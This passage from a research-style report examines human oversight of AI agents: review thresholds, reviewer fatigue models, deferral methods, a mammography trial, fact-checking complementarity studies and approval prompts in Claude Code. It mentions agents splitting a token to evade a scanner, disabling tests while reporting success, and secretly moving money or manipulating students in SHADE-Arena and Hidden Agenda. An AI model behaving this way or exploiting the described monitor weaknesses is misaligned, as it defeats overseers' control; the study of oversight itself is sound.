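The test configuration has the highest chance of harm, but reviewing the possible leak averts ten times as much damage. That review takes an hour, though, in which a reviewer could instead examine ten shared-branch cases and avert $640. Possible leaks still deserve attention, and a quicker way to investigate them, or more staff, would be valuable.

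Under this approach, the threshold is the gain from reviewing the last case that reviewers have time for that day, so it changes with the workload. When there are twice as many suspicious actions, the same reviewers cover a smaller share of them, and an action that would have gone to a person on Monday may not on Tuesday. A fixed threshold avoids this inconsistency but lets the queue grow. Either way, the organisation has to decide what happens to actions that nobody reviews in time.

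### What a lower miss rate costs in staff

Suppose an organisation's agents take 50,000 actions a day and its classifier flags 2% of them. Reviewers then receive 1,000 flags a day, which take 100 hours to review at six minutes each. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on flags, the organisation needs 17 reviewers.

The number of extra human reviews needed to halve the classifier's miss rate by lowering the threshold depends on how well the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of the 50,000 actions are harmful, that the classifier now misses 20 of them, and that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The current miss and false-alarm rates then determine how many false alarms each lower threshold would produce.

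| Classifier's miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Reviewer-hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 1,000 | 100 | 17 |
| 10% | 5.0% | about 2,600 | about 260 | 43 |
| 5% | 10.0% | about 5,100 | about 510 | 85 |

Lowering the threshold enough to halve the miss rate would take 26 more reviewers and flag ten more harmful actions a day. If reviewers miss 20% of the harmful actions they see, they would stop eight of those ten, with almost 20 hours of work for each one stopped. At $60 an hour, that is about $1,200 per harmful action stopped. The lower threshold would be well worth the money if each action did $10,000 of damage, but not if each did $1,000.

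Review could also take many more hours than the table suggests. The bell curves imply that most missed actions have scores just below the threshold. If their scores are instead no different from those of ordinary actions, the missed actions are scattered at random among the 49,000 unflagged ones, and reviewers would have to read half of these to find ten of the twenty. That would take 2,450 hours a day. For this kind of miss, a different classifier or better evidence about each action would probably help more than lowering the threshold.

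Giving reviewers more time is another option. If spending 12 minutes per flag instead of six reduced their miss rate from 20% to 10%, they would stop 72 of the 80 harmful actions now in the queue. Lowering the threshold would put 90 harmful actions in the queue, and reviewers would stop the same number, 72. Longer reviews would add 100 hours of work a day, compared with nearly 160 for the lower threshold. The organisation would have to test whether longer reviews improve accuracy this much.

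### Sharing cases among several reviewers

When several reviewers have limited time, giving a case to the person most likely to get it right can reduce the number of correct decisions overall. Suppose one reviewer is right about 95% of payment cases and 90% of login cases, while a colleague is right about 90% and 60%. Each has time for one more case, and one of each kind is waiting. Giving the payment case to the stronger reviewer and the login case to the colleague would yield 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases would yield 1.8, even though the stronger reviewer is slightly more accurate on payment cases.

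Alves and colleagues designed a method called DeCCaF to solve this problem for larger teams. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. An optimisation program then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The organisation can change the capacities from day to day without retraining the models, which matters because staff work different shifts and take leave. DeCCaF also needs only one reviewer's judgement per training case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every reviewer to judge every case.

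In tests on fraud detection, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, the teams consisted of nine synthetic analysts, whose errors Alves and colleagues generated from the features of each case. Fraud detection also suits the method fairly well, because a bank often learns eventually whether a payment was fraudulent and can check its analysts' decisions against the outcome. An organisation that never learns whether an agent's false report was deliberate has less data to train on.

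### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF limits how many cases a reviewer receives but treats the reviewer as equally accurate from the first case to the last. If accuracy falls with workload, sending a case to a person makes errors more likely on every later case they review. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that takes this effect into account.

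FALCON decides whether the machine or the person should judge each case, based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled. The simulated person's accuracy rises as they warm up and falls as they tire. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% early in the session and then declines towards 70%. FALCON can therefore give a hard case to the person early in the session and a similar one to the machine later on. It learns its policy by trial and error over many simulated sessions, earning a reward for each correct decision. A penalty keeps the share of cases sent to people within set limits, such as 55% to 65%.

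Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, including when the reviewer tired in a way that had not occurred in training. The reviewers were all simulated, and their accuracy depended only on workload, so a tired reviewer was as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one. Short breaks had no effect, and accuracy recovered fully between sessions. Real reviewers differ on all these points, and the value of the method depends on how closely the assumed relationship between workload and accuracy matches theirs.

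*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies a simpler model of fatigue to approving an agent's actions. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, choosing many difficult ones, and scored their risk with fixed rules and a language model. He first assumed that the reviewer never made mistakes, and set a penalty of 50 for letting a forbidden action through and 1 for a needless escalation. Under these assumptions, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

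He then simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity *C*, and less and less after that. After *n* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)]

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch half of the dangerous actions after 50 reviews and one in five after 65. With this reviewer, escalating everything was no longer the safest policy.

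| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond these points, escalating more actions lowers safety because harmless actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for later dangerous ones. But the safest policy still sends the reviewer far more actions than they can judge reliably, such as 80 of the 125 at a capacity of 10. This is safer because an exhausted reviewer in this model still catches one dangerous action in five, while actions that the guard allows automatically get no further check. The results therefore do not support limiting escalation to the number of cases a reviewer can handle comfortably, at least when the classifier is this weak.

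Turan acknowledges that the decline in safety follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The percentages also come from one small set of actions that he labelled alone. If reviewers do tire as the model assumes, an easy precaution is to show them the cases with the highest expected gain first, while they are fresh. This is possible in a review queue but not when an agent is waiting for approval of its next command.

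### Sending part of a case

Reviewers can also save time by judging only part of each case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts they should judge. In the paper's method, a language model rates every aspect of a case, people rate a few, and a statistical model combines the ratings to predict the final decision.

A human rating is most valuable when it varies in ways the machine's rating cannot predict and that variation affects the final decision. In the simplest version of the method, its value is the unpredictable variance multiplied by the square of the rating's effect on the decision. If the machine always scores originality two points too high, subtracting two points corrects the error, so a large gap between human and machine ratings is not by itself a reason to ask a person. If the machine gives every case the same originality score, that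 score provides no information, and a person's rating is much more valuable.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects such as clarity and the strength of the evidence. Predictions using human ratings on three aspects were almost as accurate as those using all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much people and the machine disagreed, worked considerably worse. However, a language model extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, rather than people rating each aspect separately. The researchers warn that this probably makes the predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice.

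If the method were applied to agents, the reviewer might decide only whether the user had authorised a deletion, while the classifier assessed whether the deletion was dangerous. This division would suit the errors that Anthropic found in auto mode, where the classifier usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. It would be riskier for a case whose parts make sense only together, such as the agent that split an access token in two to get past a scanner.

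### A randomised trial: mammography screening

The best evidence on using scores to allocate cases to real experts comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a breast X-ray used to screen for cancer. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure that used an AI system's risk score to determine whether one or two radiologists would read the images.

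*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 or more they could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look at the images. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

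*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
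| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening missed | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading, and screening missed a smaller share of cancers. The difference in interval cancers is less certain. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true rate could be somewhat higher with AI support. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

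The threshold probably does not explain the better detection. It removed the second reader from most examinations and added no readers to the rest, which should, if anything, have led to more misses. The scores and marks are a more likely cause, since they showed radiologists where to look and how suspicious to be. Less tiring workloads may also have helped, but the trial did not test these explanations separately. It also did not compare thresholds, so it cannot show that 10 was the best one.

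Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists were told to recall women in the 1.2% of examinations the system scored highest, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, and 11 of the 16 read over 5,000 examinations a year. Few organisations have reviewers with comparable practice in judging agent transcripts.

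These results apply only partly to AI oversight. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial supports going from two readers to one for low-risk cases. Oversight pipelines usually go from one reader to none. A classifier's misses therefore matter much more than they did in the trial, because a harmful case with a low score has no second chance of being detected.

Pathology reports and a regional cancer registry also showed which women had cancer, including many whom screening had missed, so the researchers could measure the miss rate. Harm in a transcript, however, may never be discovered, and reviewers may not agree on what counts as harm. When Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. Sánchez's review found that AI support helped doctors with well-defined detection tasks,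 but that the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis showed no benefit. Working out why an agent disabled a test is probably closer to open-ended diagnosis than to finding a tumour in an image.

Scores may also be less stable in AI oversight than in mammography. The makers of the mammography system calibrated it to give about 10% of examinations the top score, but in the trial only 7.2% received it. That shift reduced the radiologists' workload, but a shift in the other direction would have increased it. In AI oversight, developers replace their agents every few months, and some agents have tried to evade the checks on them, whereas tumours do not change in response to screening. A threshold that works for one agent may therefore send too many or too few of its successor's transcripts to a person.

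## Combining human and machine ratings and assisting the reviewer

In the MASAI trial, the AI system's score determined how many radiologists read an examination, and the radiologists could also see the score. An organisation that checks AI output can do either without the other. It can use the machine's rating on some cases and human ratings on the others, which researchers call hybridization, or it can show the machine's work to a reviewer who then makes the judgement. Both methods aim at complementarity, which means that people and machine together are more accurate than either alone. This is a demanding standard because a reviewer who improves with a machine's help may still be less accurate than the machine alone.

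### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods at the AI developer Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot were factually accurate. The team took 1,918 sentences from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the team treated the majority verdict as the truth.

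The LLM judge was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human demonstrations to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out relevant quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. They used the most common verdict as the judge's rating and the share of runs that produced it as the judge's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", the judge's rating was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

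For comparison, the team recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill in fact-checking. These raters did their own research without the judge's help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among a sentence's raters was right 80.6% of the time, 7.1 percentage points below the judge's 87.7%.

The combined system used the judge's rating when the judge's confidence exceeded 62%, and the human majority's rating for the other 280 sentences. This is a simple form of the deferral described in the previous section, based only on the judge's confidence. The figures for the 1,638 sentences decided by the judge are calculated from the published ones.

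| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences with low confidence | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| Combined | 89.3% | 71.3% | about 92% |

The gain is the share of cases that people decide, multiplied by how much more accurate they are than the judge on those cases:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

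Adding this to the judge's 87.7% gives the 89.3% that Jain and colleagues report, or about 30 more correct ratings. People were also less accurate on the 280 sentences than on the rest, but only by 11 points, compared with 32 for the judge. Reviewers can therefore be useful on cases they find difficult, as long as those cases are even harder for the machine.

Hybridization left most of the judge's mistakes uncorrected. About 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences it had kept. Sending those sentences to people as well would have introduced more mistakes than it corrected, because the human majority was right on only 82% of those sentences. The gain also required about 61 hours of human rating (5.5 ratings on each of 280 sentences, at the raters' average speed of 25 ratings an hour), or two hours for every additional correct rating. A developer might spend that much time on a test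 set it will use for years, but probably not on routine monitoring.

The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which it measured the result. The threshold therefore partly fits chance features of that dataset, and the reported significance level (p = 0.012) does not account for this. The combined system beat the judge over a range of thresholds below 74%, so the evidence that there was a gain is stronger than the evidence for its size. Later waves used new human ratings but the same sentences, so they did not show how well the threshold would work on new material.

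### What to show the reviewer

The other method is to show reviewers the machine's output. An early example was CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to point out bugs in code for human reviewers. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people who used it did not outperform CriticGPT on its own.

In a second wave of the experiment, Jain and colleagues gave raters various kinds of assistance on the 611 sentences where the judge's confidence was 75% or lower. Their main analysis covers the 280 that hybridization had assigned to people. The judge is less accurate than the raters on those sentences, so its verdicts could mislead them, but its search results might still save them work.

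The team compared ten conditions, one without assistance and nine with different displays, each with a separate group of about 72 people. The displays drew on the judge's search results, its evidence (word-for-word quotations it selected from web pages), its reasoning about each claim, its verdict, and its confidence. All displays with evidence also included the search results. One display, modelled on a debate, presented two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

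The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, which is lower than that of a majority vote. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the group without assistance.

| What raters saw | When the judge was right | When the judge was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7%, no clear change |
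| Search results and evidence | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change | 73.3%, better |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | 84% to 86%, better | Worse | No clear change |
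| Two opposed outputs | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9%, no clear change |

Three displays caused over-reliance, which means following a machine's judgement where the person would have done better alone. All three showed the verdict with supporting reasoning or a confidence figure. When raters saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences that the judge had rated correctly, compared with 71.3% unaided. But on the sentences that the judge had got wrong, they were right on only about 45%, compared with 61.5% unaided, as implied by their overall accuracy of 69.8% on the 280 sentences.

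These effects nearly cancelled out because the judge was right on only about 60% of these sentences. A 15-point gain on 60% of cases raises overall accuracy by 9 points, and a 16-point loss on the other 40% lowers it by more than 6. If the judge had been right on 90% of the cases, the same gain and loss would have raised the raters' accuracy by about 12 points. A developer who tested this display on ordinary cases could therefore conclude that it works well, then find that it does little for reviewers who see only the cases a classifier is unsure about.

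Evidence without a verdict was the only display that helped when the judge was right and did no harm when it was wrong, possibly because the quotations saved raters some searching but left the conclusion to them. The judge may also have reasoned badly from good evidence, in which case the quotations would have been useful even when its verdict was wrong. Search results alone were probably too much to read, since raters spent longest on that display and gained nothing.

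The case for evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. Its overall advantage had a p-value of 0.023, but the team compared nine displays with no assistance. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one doing this well by luck. Evidence also significantly outperformed only two of the other displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence. The finding on over-reliance is firmer, because the loss on sentences that the judge got wrong had a p-value below 0.001 for the two displays that combined evidence, reasoning and verdict.

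Raters over-relied on the assistant even though the instructions warned that it made mistakes, and the display repeated this warning above the judge's output and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect. In a related test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who were right on at least 80% of their sentences, but those who saw the verdict and reasoning still did much worse than unaided raters when the judge was wrong. All nine displays also made raters slower.

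The debate display produced neither over-reliance nor any benefit, perhaps because raters ignored it. It contained twice as much text as any other display, and the judge had no training in arguing for an assigned side. The result is therefore a poor test of debate as an oversight method.

### Practice and assistance

To measure the combined effect of hybridization and assistance, the team collected enough additional ratings with the evidence display to take majority votes. With this assistance, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. By the same arithmetic as before, this should add 0.146 × 24.0 ≈ 3.5 points to the judge's accuracy. Jain and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 91.3%, which is 2 points higher than hybridization without assistance and 3.6 points higher than the judge alone.

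However, this wave was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones, and practice may explain much of the improvement. Results from a third wave, whose raters had more experience of fact-checking, make this likely. Without assistance, their individual accuracy on the whole dataset was 82.7%, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, their unaided accuracy was 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that raters in the previous wave achieved after seeing evidence.

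| Human ratings in the combined system | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| First wave, no assistance | 89.3% |
| Repeat wave open to earlier participants, evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no assistance | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

The practised raters gained nothing measurable from the evidence, and the full display significantly lowered their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. People who know how to find the relevant source have less use for someone else's quotations, and they lose more accuracy by deferring to a verdict that is often wrong. The combined system was still more accurate than the judge in every wave, so hybridization helped for longer than assistance did.

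Reviewers who handle similar cases every day will probably resemble the third wave. A display that helps new staff may be useless to them a few months later. The waves also differed in timing and in the number of ratings per sentence, so the experiment can't completely separate the effect of practice from the effects of these differences.

### The same method on nine kinds of question

Fact-checking suits hybridization well because anyone with a search engine and some patience can do it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up project that Jain also directed, covered a wider range of tasks. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and included graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories, obscure facts, and conversations in which an AI assistant may have been deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered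 every question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. About 420 people recruited online also answered questions and stated their confidence, and the researchers combined up to three human answers into a majority vote.

They set aside 300 questions that were too easy for the model, then used 634 of the rest to choose the thresholds and the other 952 to measure the results. This split avoids the main weakness of the earlier experiment.

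The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best combined system reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, or four questions out of 952. The gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Sending people only those questions would have raised accuracy by 8.9 points instead of 0.4. People could therefore have helped modestly, but the model's confidence gave almost no indication of which questions to send them.

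The failure was worst on the deception transcripts, which are closest to the material in an oversight pipeline. Xu and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best measure of confidence reached 0.81 on a sample of difficult questions from across the benchmark, but all 39 measures they tried were close to 0.5 on 306 deception transcripts.

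Better calibration would not solve this problem. A model that is right on 77% of transcripts and assigns 77% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which transcripts a person should review. Recalibration can stretch or shift the scores, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original scores don't differ between them.

One set of transcripts came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent carries out an office task while secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as moving money to an unauthorised account. Participants judged whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. The model was right on 57.8% of these transcripts and the human majority on 42.2%. About 67% of the transcripts were deceptive, so calling all of them suspicious would have been more accurate than either.

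Yet people and the model disagreed on 60% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one must be right, so a perfect method for choosing between them would have reached roughly 80% accuracy. People tended to notice frauds familiar from everyday life, such as inappropriate emails. The model was better at finding a wrong amount in a routine series of payments, which requires comparing each action with its instructions. In Hidden Agenda, a set of conversations in which an AI tutor tries to manipulate a student, people caught attempts to extract personal information and the model caught suspicious links. An organisation might use these differences to decide who reviews what, but Xu and colleagues found them by reading the disagreements afterwards, and nobody has yet tested them as a rule for assigning new cases.

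### Why one study found a gain and the other hardly any

The formula for the gain explains most of the difference. Hybridization improves accuracy only if people are more accurate than the machine on the cases they receive. In the fact-checking experiment, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the machine on the sentences with the lowest confidence. But on the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the human majority scored 35.2% and the model 37.7%, so sending all of these questions to people would have slightly lowered overall accuracy.

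This happened because people also got many of the model's missed questions wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist academic questions, the model scored 19.3% and the human majority 12.5%. For example, a low-confidence answer about a Scarlatti sonata is probably wrong, but a random member of the public is unlikely to correct it. Experts might have corrected it, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the results could be very different with experts.

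The two studies agree on the task they have in common. On the benchmark's 180 test questions that people could answer by searching the web, hybridization raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This 1.6-point gain is the same as in the fact-checking experiment, but it comes from only three questions. The combined system gained four questions across the whole benchmark, including these three. The method may therefore work on this kind of task, even though the average gain was small and it made no difference on several other kinds.

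Some of the gap probably also comes from how the researchers chose their thresholds, because a threshold chosen on separate questions can't benefit from a chance fit to the test questions. GPT-5-mini was newer than the fact-checking judge, so it may have left fewer errors for people to correct, and its training data may have included some of the public test questions. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

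Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the second improvement was not statistically significant.

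The researchers interpret this asymmetry as over-reliance, reporting that people adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But assisted people did no worse on these questions than unassisted people, so this is not over-reliance in the stricter sense that Jain and colleagues used. The assistance added almost nothing where the model was wrong. This is still disappointing for an oversight pipeline, because correcting the machine's mistakes is the reason for sending cases to a person.

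The other kind of assistance divided each question into about nine smaller ones. The model answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model assembled the final answer. On 20 questions that required looking up several separate facts, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. But the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, a tutor had tried to make a student click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model divided the case into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This is a serious risk for any pipeline in which reviewers judge only parts of a case, because they can answer every part correctly without being asked the question that decides the case.

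### The average over many experiments

Neither result is unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 earlier experiments, which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that automates this work by finding new papers, deciding whether they qualify, extracting the numbers and updating the estimates. The system's October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

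Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A positive value means people working with AI did better.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Whichever was better, people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it. The negative values mean that most organisations in these experiments would have done better to let either the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, work alone. This is striking, given how much AI systems improved between the two analyses. The same was true of CriticGPT.

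The comparison with the better party is less certain than the other comparison. It uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone, and removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the estimated effect from −0.35 to −0.20. The test is also rather strict, because when people and AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment does so partly by luck, and the combination has to beat that score. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is weak evidence about any particular pipeline.

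According to MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the three researchers work, the 2024 analysis found that combinations of people and AI did best where people alone outperformed the AI alone, and on tasks that involved creating content. Most oversight work involves making decisions rather than creating content, increasingly on tasks where the AI outperforms people.

*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained most from AI when the AI was stronger than they were. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since a weaker person has more to gain from help but is still unlikely to add anything to the AI. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, compared with both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two (p = 0.031). This gives some support for dividing the work rather than having both judge the same thing. Crowdworkers benefited less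 from AI than others did, and the participants in both complementarity studies were crowdworkers.

These patterns are only suggestive. The researchers tested each factor separately and did not correct for the number of factors, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Another limitation is that AI agents extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions on whether to include a paper.

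*AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas the fact-checking experiment found that showing reasoning with a verdict could do harm. These findings can both be true because in many experiments the AI is usually right, so an explanation that persuades people to follow it raises their accuracy. Jain and colleagues found the harm in the cases where the AI was most often wrong.

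Telling reviewers whether their decisions were correct may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and separates those that gave participants this feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people received both feedback and explanations, but to do worse when they received explanations without feedback. People may need to learn when explanations are unreliable before they can use them well. This evidence comes from comparing studies rather than from an experiment that varied the feedback, but it is a concern for oversight, where a reviewer may close hundreds of cases without learning which were real.

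### When a person adds accuracy

A person adds accuracy if they are right more often than the machine on the cases they receive. Their average accuracy over all cases is a poor guide to this. The fact-checkers were less accurate than the judge overall but more accurate on the cases they received. The people in the second study were also less accurate overall, and they were no better than the machine on the low-confidence questions.

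A human reviewer's most dependable advantage over the machine is probably information the machine lacks, such as what an engineer meant to let a coding agent do. People in both complementarity studies had little information that the model lacked, so the results may underestimate what a reviewer with such information can contribute. They may also overestimate what a reviewer can contribute with only the transcript the model saw and ten minutes to read it.

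The pipeline also needs a way to send the right cases to the person. Routing by confidence worked reasonably well for fact-checking but not at all for deception. Where it fails, an organisation can try routing by type, for example by sending attempts at social manipulation to people and wrong payment amounts to the classifier. It should test any such rule on cases it did not use to devise the rule.

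When the classifier is unsure about a case, the evidence favours showing the reviewer source material, such as a command that disabled a test and the report that all tests passed, and withholding the classifier's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own. Showing the verdict first is more defensible when the classifier is nearly always right, but then the reviewer adds little whether or not they see it.

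Both studies also counted every mistake equally, although missing harm is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose that 10 of 100 cases are harmful. A classifier misses five of them and raises no false alarms, while a reviewer misses one and wrongly flags nine harmless cases. The classifier is more accurate (95% versus 90%), but at the costs in the previous section's example ($1,000 for a harmful action and $50 for a wrong block), its mistakes would cost $5,000 and the reviewer's $1,450. Neither study reports its results in a form that allows this calculation.

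Accuracy is harder to define for questions of value. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues made a similar claim about values in a blog post. A commenter objected that people's answers depend on how a question is framed, and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide. Bridgers replied that the claim concerns where values come from, and that people can still be wrong about them in practice. On this view, a reviewer's hurried answer is fallible evidence of what people would endorse after reflection, and a good prediction might sometimes be better evidence. But checking those predictions would still require human judgements to compare them with.

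An organisation can test whether its reviewers add accuracy by having experts settle a sample of the cases that reviewers receive, then scoring the classifier alone, the reviewers alone and the reviewers with assistance. The 280 sentences in the fact-checking experiment were enough to establish an 11-point difference between people and the judge. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many cases. The organisation would also have to repeat the test when it replaces the classifier or when its reviewers gain experience, because either change can reverse the result.

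## Asking people to approve an agent's actions one by one

With approval prompts, an agent pauses before each command or file change, and its user must allow or refuse the action. People therefore review a much larger share of cases than they do when cases are routed by confidence, which sends them only a small share. Turan calls approval prompts the standard safety pattern for agents that take real, irreversible actions.

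There were good reasons to make approval prompts the default. A prompt needs no classifier, comes before any damage, and goes to the person who knows best what they asked for. Phone users were also long used to apps asking for access to the camera or contacts. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that an agent can ask to run a command it chose in the middle of the task. The user has to work out what the command would do and whether it fits the job they delegated.

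In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would replace this default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier answers most approval requests in the user's place. Anthropic supported the change with the largest published test of how well people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them.

### What older research predicted

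Psychologists had studied people who supervise machines for decades before coding agents existed. The best-known paper is Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues recount in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns the operator into a supervisor and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers found that reliable automation makes people complacent, so they monitor it less. After an agent has behaved well for a month, its user therefore has less reason to check its commands and less practice in understanding them.

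In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied vigilance, the ability to sustain attention over time, by having people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour, they were missing more of these. An approver's task is similarly monotonous, but somewhat different because they must respond to every prompt instead of watching for an occasional event.

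Rare targets are also easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who almost always answer "nothing here" learn to stop searching sooner. Someone who approves an agent's commands gives the same answer nearly every time. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to the warnings in security dialogs after seeing them repeatedly.

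All of this predicts that approvers will miss some dangerous commands, and more as a session goes on, but not how many they will miss. The participants who searched for rare tools still found about 70% of them, which would be a respectable result for a safeguard.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

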